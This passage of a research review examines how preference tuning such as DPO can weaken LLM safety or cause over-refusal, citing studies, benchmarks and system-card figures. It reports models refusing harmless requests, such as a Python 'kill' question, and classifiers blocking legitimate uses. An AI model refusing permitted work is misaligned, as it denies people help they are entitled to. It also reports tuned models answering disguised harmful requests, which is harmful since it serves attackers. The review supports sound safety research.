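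Some of the counts do not match the reported rates. After plain DPO, the counts imply 90 harmful answers for LLaMA, but the reported rate of 36.7% of 240 gives 88. The counts imply 12 for Qwen and 26 for OLMo, while the rates give 15 and 22. The ReDiPO counts all match. A difference of two answers cannot change the result for LLaMA, but the change for OLMo is so small that its direction is uncertain.

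The test also shows only that these two versions of LLaMA differ, not that another run of plain DPO would give the same result. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) repeated each training run with three random seeds. In one supervised fine-tuning set-up, the three resulting copies of Gemma-2 2B failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests.

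It is unclear why only LLaMA regressed. It was the least safe of the three models to begin with, so it probably had more answers close to the border between refusing and complying. Plain DPO also reduced its accuracy on formatting instructions from 74.3% to 64.5% and increased the average length of its HarmBench answers from 60 words to 123, which would fit with full answers replacing short refusals. ReDiPO used the same model, settings and number of training steps, but its answers stayed at 59 words. The choice of pairs is therefore a more likely cause of the regression than DPO itself.

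One possible difference is that the control's pairs did not go through the safety gate. Samuel and colleagues describe these pairs in terms of reward differences without mentioning the gate, so some may have contained unsafe responses. This is unlikely to explain so large a change, since the gate removed only 1.2% of LLaMA's candidates, but it is possible.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO can make a model less safe even when the chosen responses are refusals of harmful requests. In the experiments described earlier, this training cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate by more than half and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Razin and colleagues attribute the drop to likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability during training and other responses gain it. They call the displacement benign if those other responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic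 if they are much worse.

The mechanism is easiest to follow with one-word responses. A language model turns the prompt into an internal vector $h$, and it has a vector $W_z$ for every word $z$. The word's logit is the product $W_z \cdot h$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$, so the logit of each word changes in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}})$$

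Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, one for negative meaning and one for emphasis, and training prefers "No" to "Never". With invented numbers and a total movement of five times the difference between the vectors, the result is:

| Word | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Never (rejected) | (1.2, 1) | −6.2 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
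| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1.0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Training has made "No" far more likely than "Never", as intended. But "Never" is more emphatic than "No" and slightly more negative, so moving the model away from it also moves the model away from negative answers. "Yes" therefore becomes more likely, although it appears nowhere in the training data. Razin and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words whose probability rose most.

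Two refusals of the same harmful request are similar to each other, like "No" and "Never". For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues took requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were refusals or neither was. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the pairs, and so did training only on pairs with no refusals. In pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, the two responses were usually less similar by the researchers' measure. A filter that keeps only pairs where a safe response is preferred over an unsafe one should therefore remove many of the pairs that lower refusal rates, without measuring similarity.

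The researchers' own filter ranks pairs by their CHES scores, adjusted for length, and keeps the 5% whose two responses are least similar. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. A simpler method adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for producing the chosen response. This also prevented the fall, but it raised refusal rates less than the filter did.

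Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is always harmful, and many DPO runs improve safety. Displacement also may not explain the LLaMA regression, because the control used mostly harmless prompts and pairs selected for large differences in quality, whose responses were probably less alike. A developer can check for displacement by recording the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training, although a fall does not show which other responses became more likely.

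### Pairs from several models

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that taking the two responses in a preference pair from different models can give worse results than using the model's own responses, even though mixing models is an obvious way to avoid pairs that are too similar. They started with six models of seven or eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on general and safety data. For 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, they built preference pairs in several ways and trained each model on them with DPO.

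The test used 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5. A second measure counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Source of the pairs | Harmful answers (GPT-4o) | Answers without a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen response over the model's own | 57% | 86% |
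| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Best over worst from six similar-sized models | 28% | 63% |
| Best over worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Dataset's own human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Best over worst of the model's own responses | 14% | 54% |

All six models had the lowest rate, as judged by GPT-4o, when they were tuned on their own responses. The source of the preference pairs made little difference to general knowledge and reasoning scores, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

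Wang and colleagues attribute safety regressions to pairs that are too easy to tell apart. A linear classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. They infer that the model learned to recognise a style of writing instead of what makes an answer safe. They also found that pairs that were very hard to tell apart gave poor results, and that safety was best with pairs of intermediate difficulty.

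The researchers could not identify the stylistic cue. They tried three changes to one set of pairs, each in a separate run. The attack success rate, originally 51%, was 49% when they matched the lengths of the responses, 60% when they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they matched how relevant the responses were to the prompt. With only 100 requests, any of these differences could be due to chance.

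The experiment also confounds where the responses came from with how the better one was chosen. In the first three rows of the table, the source alone determined the label, and nobody checked that the chosen response was safer. This is a serious problem for the first row, because Kumar and colleagues' automated judge labelled most of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. A fairer comparison uses only the rows in which a reward model picked the best and worst responses. In those rows, the model's own responses gave 14%, against 22% and 28% for the mixed pools, a much smaller gap.

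The pool of 11 models, whose pairs produced the most refusals, even does better on the other measure. The models trained on their own responses may have given more harmless answers that were not refusals, or more harmful answers that scored below 5. Wang and colleagues compared data sources with each other, so their results do not show how much DPO changed safety.

Razin and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on their own responses, which seems to conflict with these findings. However, their models already refused most harmful requests before this training, so both responses in a pair were often refusals. Wang and colleagues sampled several responses from less heavily trained models and paired the best with the worst, which should give a clearer contrast. Both results are consistent with the view that the two responses should differ mainly in safety. ReDiPO's rewriting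 step may help for a similar reason, because it reduces style differences within pairs.

### Safety scores stage by stage

Olmo 3's developers tested their models after each stage of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report the scores below, averaged over three runs. Higher numbers are safer, and each cell gives the score after supervised fine-tuning and then after DPO:

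| Test | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (mostly plain requests) | 67.8 → 72.7 | 66.5 → 69.7 | 87.7 → 94.3 | 90.5 → 93.9 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 23.4 → 27.5 | 17.6 → 17.5 | 80.9 → 72.5 | 83.5 → 51.5 |
| DoAnythingNow (jailbreak templates) | 19.3 → 19.6 | 16.7 → 15.6 | 90.0 → 82.9 | 93.6 → 84.9 |
| StrongReject (many jailbreak methods) | 74.8 → 75.5 | 75.9 → 77.2 | 93.5 → 89.2 | 95.5 → 89.3 |

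DPO improved all four models on HarmBench, but it made both Instruct models less resistant to disguised requests. The larger model's resistance on WildJailbreak fell by 32 points. A developer who relied on HarmBench alone would have concluded that DPO made these models safer. The ReDiPO results have the same limitation, since Samuel and colleagues used only HarmBench's direct requests.

Part of the fall reflects a general shift towards compliance. The larger Instruct model also answered more harmless requests written in the same disguised style, up from 86.9% to 99.6%. The preference data may have encouraged this shift. For some of the Instruct pairs, Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge responses from four models using prompts from a general preference dataset, then paired the best response with the worst.

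Reinforcement learning then had mixed effects. On WildJailbreak, the smaller Instruct model's score fell further, to 69.1, while the larger one's recovered to 60.5. The larger Think model's score rose to 25.6, and later to 71.7 after a longer run. Later training can therefore restore safety lost during DPO, but not reliably.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, audited the 7B models with different requests and a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They sampled one response per request and measured the share of final answers that were unsafe:

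| Stage | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement over the base model. According to the audit, DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both lines. This agrees with the developers' jailbreak tests for the Instruct line but conflicts with most of their scores for Think. The direction of a modest change can therefore depend on the test requests and the judge. The results don't isolate the effect of a safety gate in either line, because the stages differ in their data and training methods.

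### When safety training survives

Preference tuning for helpfulness doesn't always undo earlier safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The 144 tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much. A safe agent has to find out the right amount or ask the user.

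Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, first on pairs in which the chosen attempt was safer, and then on pairs in which it was more helpful. Other copies received only one kind of training. The share of the safety gain that persisted is

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}(\text{both}) - \text{safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}{\text{safety}(\text{safety only}) - \text{safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

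Persistence is the share of the gain from one stage of training that remains after the next. For example, if safety on a scale from 0 to 3 were 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.3 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, the persistence of safety would be 0.8. In the experiments, it averaged 0.84 both with $\beta$ at 0.05 and with $\beta$ at 0.1. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived safety training, with average persistence of 0.11 and 0.04 for the same two values of $\beta$.

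The helpfulness and safety labels were nearly independent in Plaut's data. Helpfulness explained only about 1% of the variation in safety across the attempts used for training. The helpfulness pairs therefore did not consistently reward unsafe behaviour, which may be one reason tuning preserved safety. But in chat data, a reward for following instructions can directly discourage refusal.

Plaut says the result does not contradict earlier chat studies because the setting is different. Safety here means acting carefully on legitimate requests, whereas HarmBench mostly tests whether a model refuses harmful ones. All four models also scored poorly on safety before Plaut's training, so the experiment did not test whether the developers' original safety training would survive. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak. Even so, models that became more helpful generally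 became less safe.

### Ways to prevent a regression

The most direct way to fix a safety regression is to add preference pairs that compare a safe response with an unsafe one. Kumar et al. and Janiak et al. both found that models gave far fewer harmful answers after training on such pairs. But the pairs must favour safe behaviour, and data labelled as safety data may not.

Paramkusham tried to keep three small models safe while adapting them to medicine, law and finance through supervised fine-tuning. One method mixed in chosen responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. With this method, the two models that had safety training failed to refuse a larger share of harmful requests than with ordinary domain training, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Most of the dataset's chosen responses are helpful answers rather than refusals. Training Gemma-2 2B on the chosen responses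 alone raised the share of harmful requests it did not refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%.

Paramkusham also tried DPO on 5,000 random pairs from the same dataset, with almost no effect. The loss stayed near its starting value of 0.693, and the model ranked only about 51.5% of pairs correctly. The result is weak evidence against safety pairs in general, because the run was short and the pairs did not focus on refusals. Developers can catch this kind of failure early by watching the loss.

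**Staying close to the reference model.** A higher $\beta$ should limit how far training moves the model from the reference model, but the evidence that this protects safety is weak. In the ReDiPO experiments, Samuel and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B with a $\beta$ of 0.1, and the other two models with a $\beta$ of 0.03 and twice the learning rate, yet only LLaMA-3.1-8B clearly regressed. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the regression to these settings, but the higher $\beta$ was evidently not enough to prevent it. In Plaut's experiments, doubling $\beta$ did not change the average persistence.

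The DPO loss suggests why safety can regress. It compares the model with its reference only on the responses in the training pairs, so if those pairs contain no harmful requests, no term measures whether the model's answers to harmful requests have changed. A developer could add a penalty for any shift from the reference model on a separate set of harmful requests, but this would also preserve the unsafe answers that the reference model already gives.

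Another option is to hold the weights close to their starting values. Latif and colleagues did this while training an unsafe reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, to be safer. They used evolution strategies, which try many small random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. The unsafe share of responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9% when the weights were held close to their starting values, and only to 13.8% when they were not. The comparison isolates the effect of this restriction well, but it concerns safety training, not preference tuning for quality. It also uses only one run of each version, and the same judge scored the responses in training and testing.

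**Checking safety at each checkpoint.** A developer can test every saved version of the model and reject those that have become less safe. This works whatever the cause of the regression, but only if the test can detect it. Samuel and colleagues checked safety when they chose checkpoints, but they still accepted the regressed LLaMA model. Their check used open-ended prompts like those in training, which rarely produce harmful answers. Even on HarmBench, the model would have passed, because its rate of harmful answers rose by 0.142 and they allowed a rise of 0.15.

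A better check would use plain harmful requests, disguised ones and ordinary prompts, and would compare each checkpoint's answer to each request with the starting model's. If training turns 4% of answers from safe to unsafe and 1% from unsafe to safe, a paired test on 400 requests would include about 20 changed answers and have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold. With 240 requests, the chance is much lower. A developer who compares many checkpoints will sometimes pick one that looks safe by luck, so the chosen checkpoint needs a final test on requests that weren't used to select it.

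## Over-refusal after preference tuning

Training a model to decline harmful requests can also make it decline harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. A standard example is "How do I kill a Python process?", which a model may refuse because of the word "kill". A safety gate can contribute, because a refusal contains nothing harmful and so nearly always passes the gate's classifier.

### How gated pairs can teach refusal too broadly

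Under the safe-over-unsafe rule, preference pairs for harmful requests often have a refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. A model could learn from such pairs to refuse requests with a harmful aim, requests with dangerous-sounding words, or requests in general, because all three habits fit the data equally well.

A toy model shows the effect. Suppose the log-odds of refusing depend on three numbers:

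$$\log\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{answer})} = b + u\,d + v\,m$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the request contains dangerous-sounding words, and $m$ is 1 if its aim is harmful. Both are 1 for most harmful training requests, so each update raises $b$, $u$ and $v$ by the same amount. If they start at −5, 1 and 3, and training raises the log-odds on harmful requests by 6, refusal rates change as follows:

| Training pairs | Ordinary request | Harmless request with dangerous words | Harmful request |
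|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.7% | 1.8% | 27% |
| Harmful requests only | 4.7% | 50% | 99% |
| Plus ordinary requests with helpful answers chosen | 0.7% | 27% | 99% |
| Plus harmless requests with dangerous words, helpful answers chosen | 0.7% | 1.8% | 99% |

The ordinary requests stop $b$ from rising, but $u$ and $v$ then rise by 3 each. The model learns to rely on the aim alone only when the data includes the borderline requests. Real models use far more than three numbers, but the example shows why a large amount of ordinary data may not prevent over-refusal.

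The safe-over-unsafe rule removes the pairs that would correct over-refusal. If a harmless request has one helpful answer and one refusal, both are safe, so the rule drops the pair. It can keep the pair only if the classifier wrongly flags the helpful answer as unsafe, and the pair then favours the refusal. Suppose there are 1,000 such pairs, the helpful answer is preferred in each, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the helpful answers. The both-safe rule keeps the 900 correctly classified pairs, and the swap rule keeps those but reverses the other 100. If a developer instead lets the classifier's labels decide which response is chosen, and admits only safe-over-unsafe pairs, the training set contains only the 100 misclassified pairs, which train the model to refuse harmless requests.

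The SafeDPO experiment is the closest existing test of how a gating rule affects over-refusal. The model trained on swapped pairs refused far more harmless borderline requests than the one trained on filtered pairs. Even correct swaps add refusals to the chosen responses, so labelling mistakes need not be the cause.

Refusals also tend to be alike. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the responses. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of responses to harmless instructions but more than 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

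Refusing harmful requests in the same words does little damage, but an over-refusing model also refuses harmless requests this way. If a model used to write ten different plots for a murder mystery and now gives the same refusal seven times out of ten, its number of different responses falls from ten to four (three plots and one refusal), while its safe-response rate stays at 100%.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

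The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{harmless requests tested}}$$

XSTest, the most widely used over-refusal test, has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that XSTest's developers wrote the safe prompts by hand and made small changes to them to produce the unsafe ones. The safe prompts include words with two meanings, figurative language and dangerous-sounding actions with harmless targets. The unsafe prompts are a check, since a model that refuses nothing has an over-refusal rate of 0% but also answers all 200 unsafe prompts.

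XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so small differences in refusal rate mean little. A model that refuses 25 of them has a 10% refusal rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9% to 14.3%. The rate is also a poor guide to how often a model needlessly refuses requests in ordinary use. If one request in 200 resembles a safe XSTest prompt, refusing 32% of those would mean needlessly refusing only about 0.16% of all requests.

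OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Its developers used a language model to write harmful prompts, rewrote them to be harmless but still alarming, and had several models filter out any that remained unsafe. In tests of 25 models, those that rejected more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Its hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several strong models had refused, so high refusal rates on that subset partly result from how it was selected.

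Zhou and colleagues report that OR-Bench labels many unsafe prompts as safe. These errors would be concentrated in the hard subset. If 2% of the 80,000 prompts were unsafe, and the strong models refused half of those but only 1% of the harmless ones, they would refuse 800 unsafe prompts and 784 harmless ones. A model that refused every unsafe prompt and answered every harmless one would then have a measured over-refusal rate of about 50% on the refused prompts.

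A classifier such as Llama Guard 3 can't measure over-refusal, because it labels even a needless refusal safe. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared Llama Guard 3 with a search for common refusal phrases on XSTest answers from four versions of Gemma-2-9B:

| Version | Rate by Llama Guard 3 | Rate by text matching |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 36.0% |
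| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 0.8% | 31.6% |

By text matching, the fine-tuned model refused 90 of the 250 harmless prompts, and Llama Guard 3 found none of these refusals.

Text matching also makes mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I apologize" and "it's not appropriate", which can occur in helpful answers. The search also misses refusals that are worded unusually. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which text matching on XSTest agreed closely with human annotators, but that may not hold for models trained to refuse in varied language. A judge model asked specifically about refusals can handle these cases, as can WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which label refusals separately from harm.

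### What affects the over-refusal rate

Three groups of researchers measured XSTest refusals after safety training on models of eight or nine billion parameters:

| Study | Starting point | Safety training | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Three base models | Supervised fine-tuning | 36.0% to 62.4% |
| | | Fine-tuning with reasoning | 0.8% to 42.8% |
| | | ORPO | 31.6% to 34.4% |
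| Zhang and colleagues | One base model | Fine-tuning on fixed refusals | 9.2% |
| | | Fine-tuning on a chat model's own responses | 8.0% |
| | | Fine-tuning on natural safe answers (NEST) | 9.6% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Three chat models with refusal removed | DPO on PiKacHHU | 0.0% to 1.6% |

**Reasoning about each request.** In the first study, both kinds of supervised fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails. This large harmless share did not prevent over-refusal, which fits the toy model if few of the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. When the training responses first explained why a request was safe or harmful, over-refusal fell in all three models: from 59.6% to 42.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 36.0% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-9B, and from 62.4% to 24.0% in Qwen3-8B. Part of the Qwen drop may come from thinking mode, which was on only for the version trained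 on reasoning.

ORPO, which learns from preference pairs, reduced successful attacks more than supervised fine-tuning did and had lower over-refusal rates. But ORPO used a different set of 11,179 examples from BeaverTails, so the loss function may not explain these differences.

**Natural safe answers.** Zhang and colleagues suspected that a model learns a stock refusal as an isolated phrase. In their tests, a model learned to repeat a fixed refusal after harmful requests about as quickly as it learned to repeat a fixed, unrelated sentence. Their method, NEST, replaces these refusals with answers specific to each request. To produce the answers for supervised fine-tuning, they told a chat model to analyse why each instruction was harmful and then respond appropriately. It still began 93.9% of its answers with a stock refusal, so they weakened its safety training by briefly fine-tuning it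 on 100 harmful examples and removing the internal direction most closely linked to refusal. The share then fell to 0.21%, and the average answer length rose from 36 words to 117.

Researchers tested NEST by training Llama-3-8B on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, varying only the responses to the harmful ones. The model gave harmful answers to 35.1% of requests in the AdvBench test set with NEST, compared with 41.9% after training on fixed refusals. After further fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless instructions, these rates rose to 60.6% with NEST and 79.8% with fixed refusals. The safety training therefore lasted somewhat better with NEST, which also made refusals more varied.

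NEST did not reduce over-refusal. The model refused 24 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts after NEST, 23 after training on fixed refusals and 20 after training on the chat model's unmodified responses. The judge, GPT-4o, counted any answer that steered away from the request as a refusal, so more natural wording could not lower the rate by itself.

The reasoning data may have worked better because it also included examples in which the model considers a harmless request and decides that it is safe. NEST's explanations always describe why a request is harmful, so a model trained on them learns to refuse in more detail but gets no extra practice at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

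The *Index SLM Technical Report* compares refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote when prompted, using each as the chosen responses in its safety pairs. The rejected response came from the same model without the prompt. For a question about how to make a computer virus, the human-written refusal apologised and invited another question, while the model's own refusal named computer viruses and declined to give instructions. According to the report, the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, but its own refusals did not.

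They attribute this to perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Learning an unexpected text requires larger changes to the model. Zhang and colleagues measured this for one batch of four harmful prompts and found that the gradient, which sets the size of an update, was eight times as large for a fixed refusal as for natural answers.

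That measurement supports the Index developers' explanation, but the XSTest results do not, because fixed refusals caused no more over-refusal than natural answers did. The training methods may explain these conflicting results. In the Index pairs, the human-written refusal and the rejected response have different authors as well as different content, and DPO trains on both differences. When the model writes both responses, their styles are more similar. The Index report gives no refusal rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

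The near-zero over-refusal rates after training on PiKacHHU seem to contradict the toy model, since nearly all of those pairs concern harmful requests. The models may have become less inclined to refuse anything, as they still gave harmful answers to 23.5% of harmful requests after standard DPO. But when Kumar and colleagues presented the same pairs in order of difficulty and updated the reference model between stages, harmful answers fell to 9.9% while over-refusal stayed between 0.0% and 1.1%.

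The starting models are a more likely reason for the near-zero over-refusal rates. They had already learned to be helpful in chat, and other developers had then stopped them from refusing by removing the internal direction linked to refusal. Kumar and colleagues trained only small additions to two parts of the attention layers, which may have been unable to restore that direction and the refusals of harmless requests that came with it. Another possible reason is that the chosen responses were more varied than stock refusals, because many safe responses in the Helpful and Harmless data are evasive replies. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The rates would also be near zero if the judge checked for harm instead of refusals, so the test is worth repeating with a judge that explicitly checks for refusals.

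### Differences between languages

Most of these tests are in English. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large chat models with modified versions from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. They took 100 prompts from each of XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset, and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged which version's answer was more helpful, and the researchers defined a model's "safety cost" as the modified version's win rate.

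The cost measures how often the safety-trained version fails to win a comparison, not how often it refuses. A cost above 50% would mean that safety training made the answers worse overall. In a check on three of the models, the judge preferred the safety-trained version about 68% of the time in English and 56% in Korean, so the costs were about 32% and 44%.

The average cost in the other five languages, compared with English, depended on the model:

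| Model | Difference from English, all answers | Answers of similar length only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces helpfulness more for speakers of other languages, but their results show this for only two of the four models. They attribute the Qwen3 result to the model's weaker protection in other languages, where safety training often has no effect and so barely reduces helpfulness.

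A smaller experiment supports that explanation. The researchers trained two copies of the Qwen3-8B base model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other 20,000 ordinary multilingual ones. The measured effect on over-refusal was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. The two sets of extra data differed in language as well as content, which may have contributed to the gap.

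Refusals explained most of the loss in usefulness on the hard subset of OR-Bench. On the other two tests, the safety-trained and edited versions refused about equally often in most cases, and the judge's preferences mainly reflected how practical and complete the answers were. A model can therefore have a low over-refusal rate and still give less useful answers to sensitive questions.

### Ways to reduce over-refusal

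The most direct remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. A developer who uses the safe-over-unsafe rule has to exempt these pairs. The data should also keep pairs that favour refusing harmful requests, because rewarding only compliance could make the model comply with everything.

Zhou and colleagues offer a way to find suitable requests for a particular model. They delete parts of a refused prompt until they reach the smallest phrase that still triggers a refusal, such as "kill" in the Python question. A language model then writes new harmless prompts around these phrases, and several models check that the prompts are safe. One of these prompts is about how to tell misleading stories in a magic show. The method produced about 1,000 prompts per model. Zhou and colleagues used them for testing,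 but a developer could also train on some and test on the rest.

They also used the trigger phrases to reword refused prompts, for example by changing "kill" to "terminate". This cut over-refusal on existing benchmarks by 69% on average. Rewording helps users without changing the model, but it would not restore any variety the model lost in training.

**Separate scores for helpfulness and safety.** If a developer chooses the response with the best safety score, a bare refusal will often win. The preference-tuning version of NEST uses a helpfulness score $r$ and a harm score $c$, which is negative for safe responses. Among the safe candidates, it chooses the one with the lowest product:

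$$y_w = \arg\min_{y\ \text{safe}}\; r(y)\,c(y)$$

Suppose a stock refusal has a helpfulness score of −2 and a harm score of −1, while a safe answer that suggests legal alternatives scores 3 and −0.8. The products are 2 and −2.4, so the method selects the safe answer as the chosen response, even though the refusal's harm score is slightly better. When all the candidates are safe but some are unhelpful, the method uses an unhelpful one as the rejected response. DPO can then train the model to prefer useful safe answers to empty refusals.

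The product of the helpfulness and harm scores can rank a useless, slightly harmful response above a good one, because Zhang and colleagues accept harm scores up to 0.1. For example, a response with a helpfulness score of −10 and a harm score of 0.05 has a product of −0.5, which ranks above the −0.4 of a response with scores of 2 and −0.2. A developer could avoid this by dropping unhelpful responses before calculating the product.

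Compared with DPO on the dataset's own pairs, this method reduced harmful answers on AdvBench from 66.3% to 58.1% for Alpaca-7B and from 7.6% to 3.5% for Vicuna-7B. For Mistral-7B, the rate was below 0.2% with both methods. The researchers ran XSTest only on models trained with the supervised version, so it is unknown whether the separate scores reduce over-refusal.

**Safe partial answers.** In 2025, OpenAI proposed safe completions, an approach that judges whether the model's output is safe instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the model can name them and explain what to do after an accident, without giving instructions for making a toxic gas.

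The way a developer filters with a safety classifier affects how many safe partial answers stay in the preference data. Suppose a developer has 500 refusals and 500 safe partial answers, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the refusals and 10% of the partial answers. Removing the flagged responses leaves 495 refusals and 450 partial answers, which is only a small shift. If the developer instead picks the response with the best safety score for each prompt, nearly all the partial answers could disappear. It would be better to use the classifier only to set a minimum level of safety, then rank the remaining responses by helpfulness.

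Partial answers also make refusals harder to measure. A judge like the one in the NEST test may count a safe alternative as a refusal, while text matching may miss a real refusal that comes with an explanation. Researchers could report full answers, partial answers and refusals separately.

### Refusal rates in system cards

Developers also report refusals in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes over-refusal as very low on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. That description covers the models' own responses, but Fable 5 also has separate classifiers that can stop it from answering and pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

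Figures for these interventions vary widely because the sources measure different things. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback to the older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. It also reports that Vals AI, another tester, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

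None of these figures is an over-refusal rate, since sessions and test questions can include requests that the classifiers are meant to block. Sessions and tasks are also different units. For example, if exactly 95% of sessions had no fallback, each session had ten requests, and fallbacks were independent, only about 0.5% of requests would trigger one. Scoring also affects the results. Vals AI published one set that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

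Anthropic reports fewer false positives for Claude Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, although the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses because the model is more capable in cybersecurity. Results for Fable 5 and 5.1 can't be assumed to hold for Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A fair comparison would need the same harmless prompts, definition of a refusal and treatment of fallback answers for each model.
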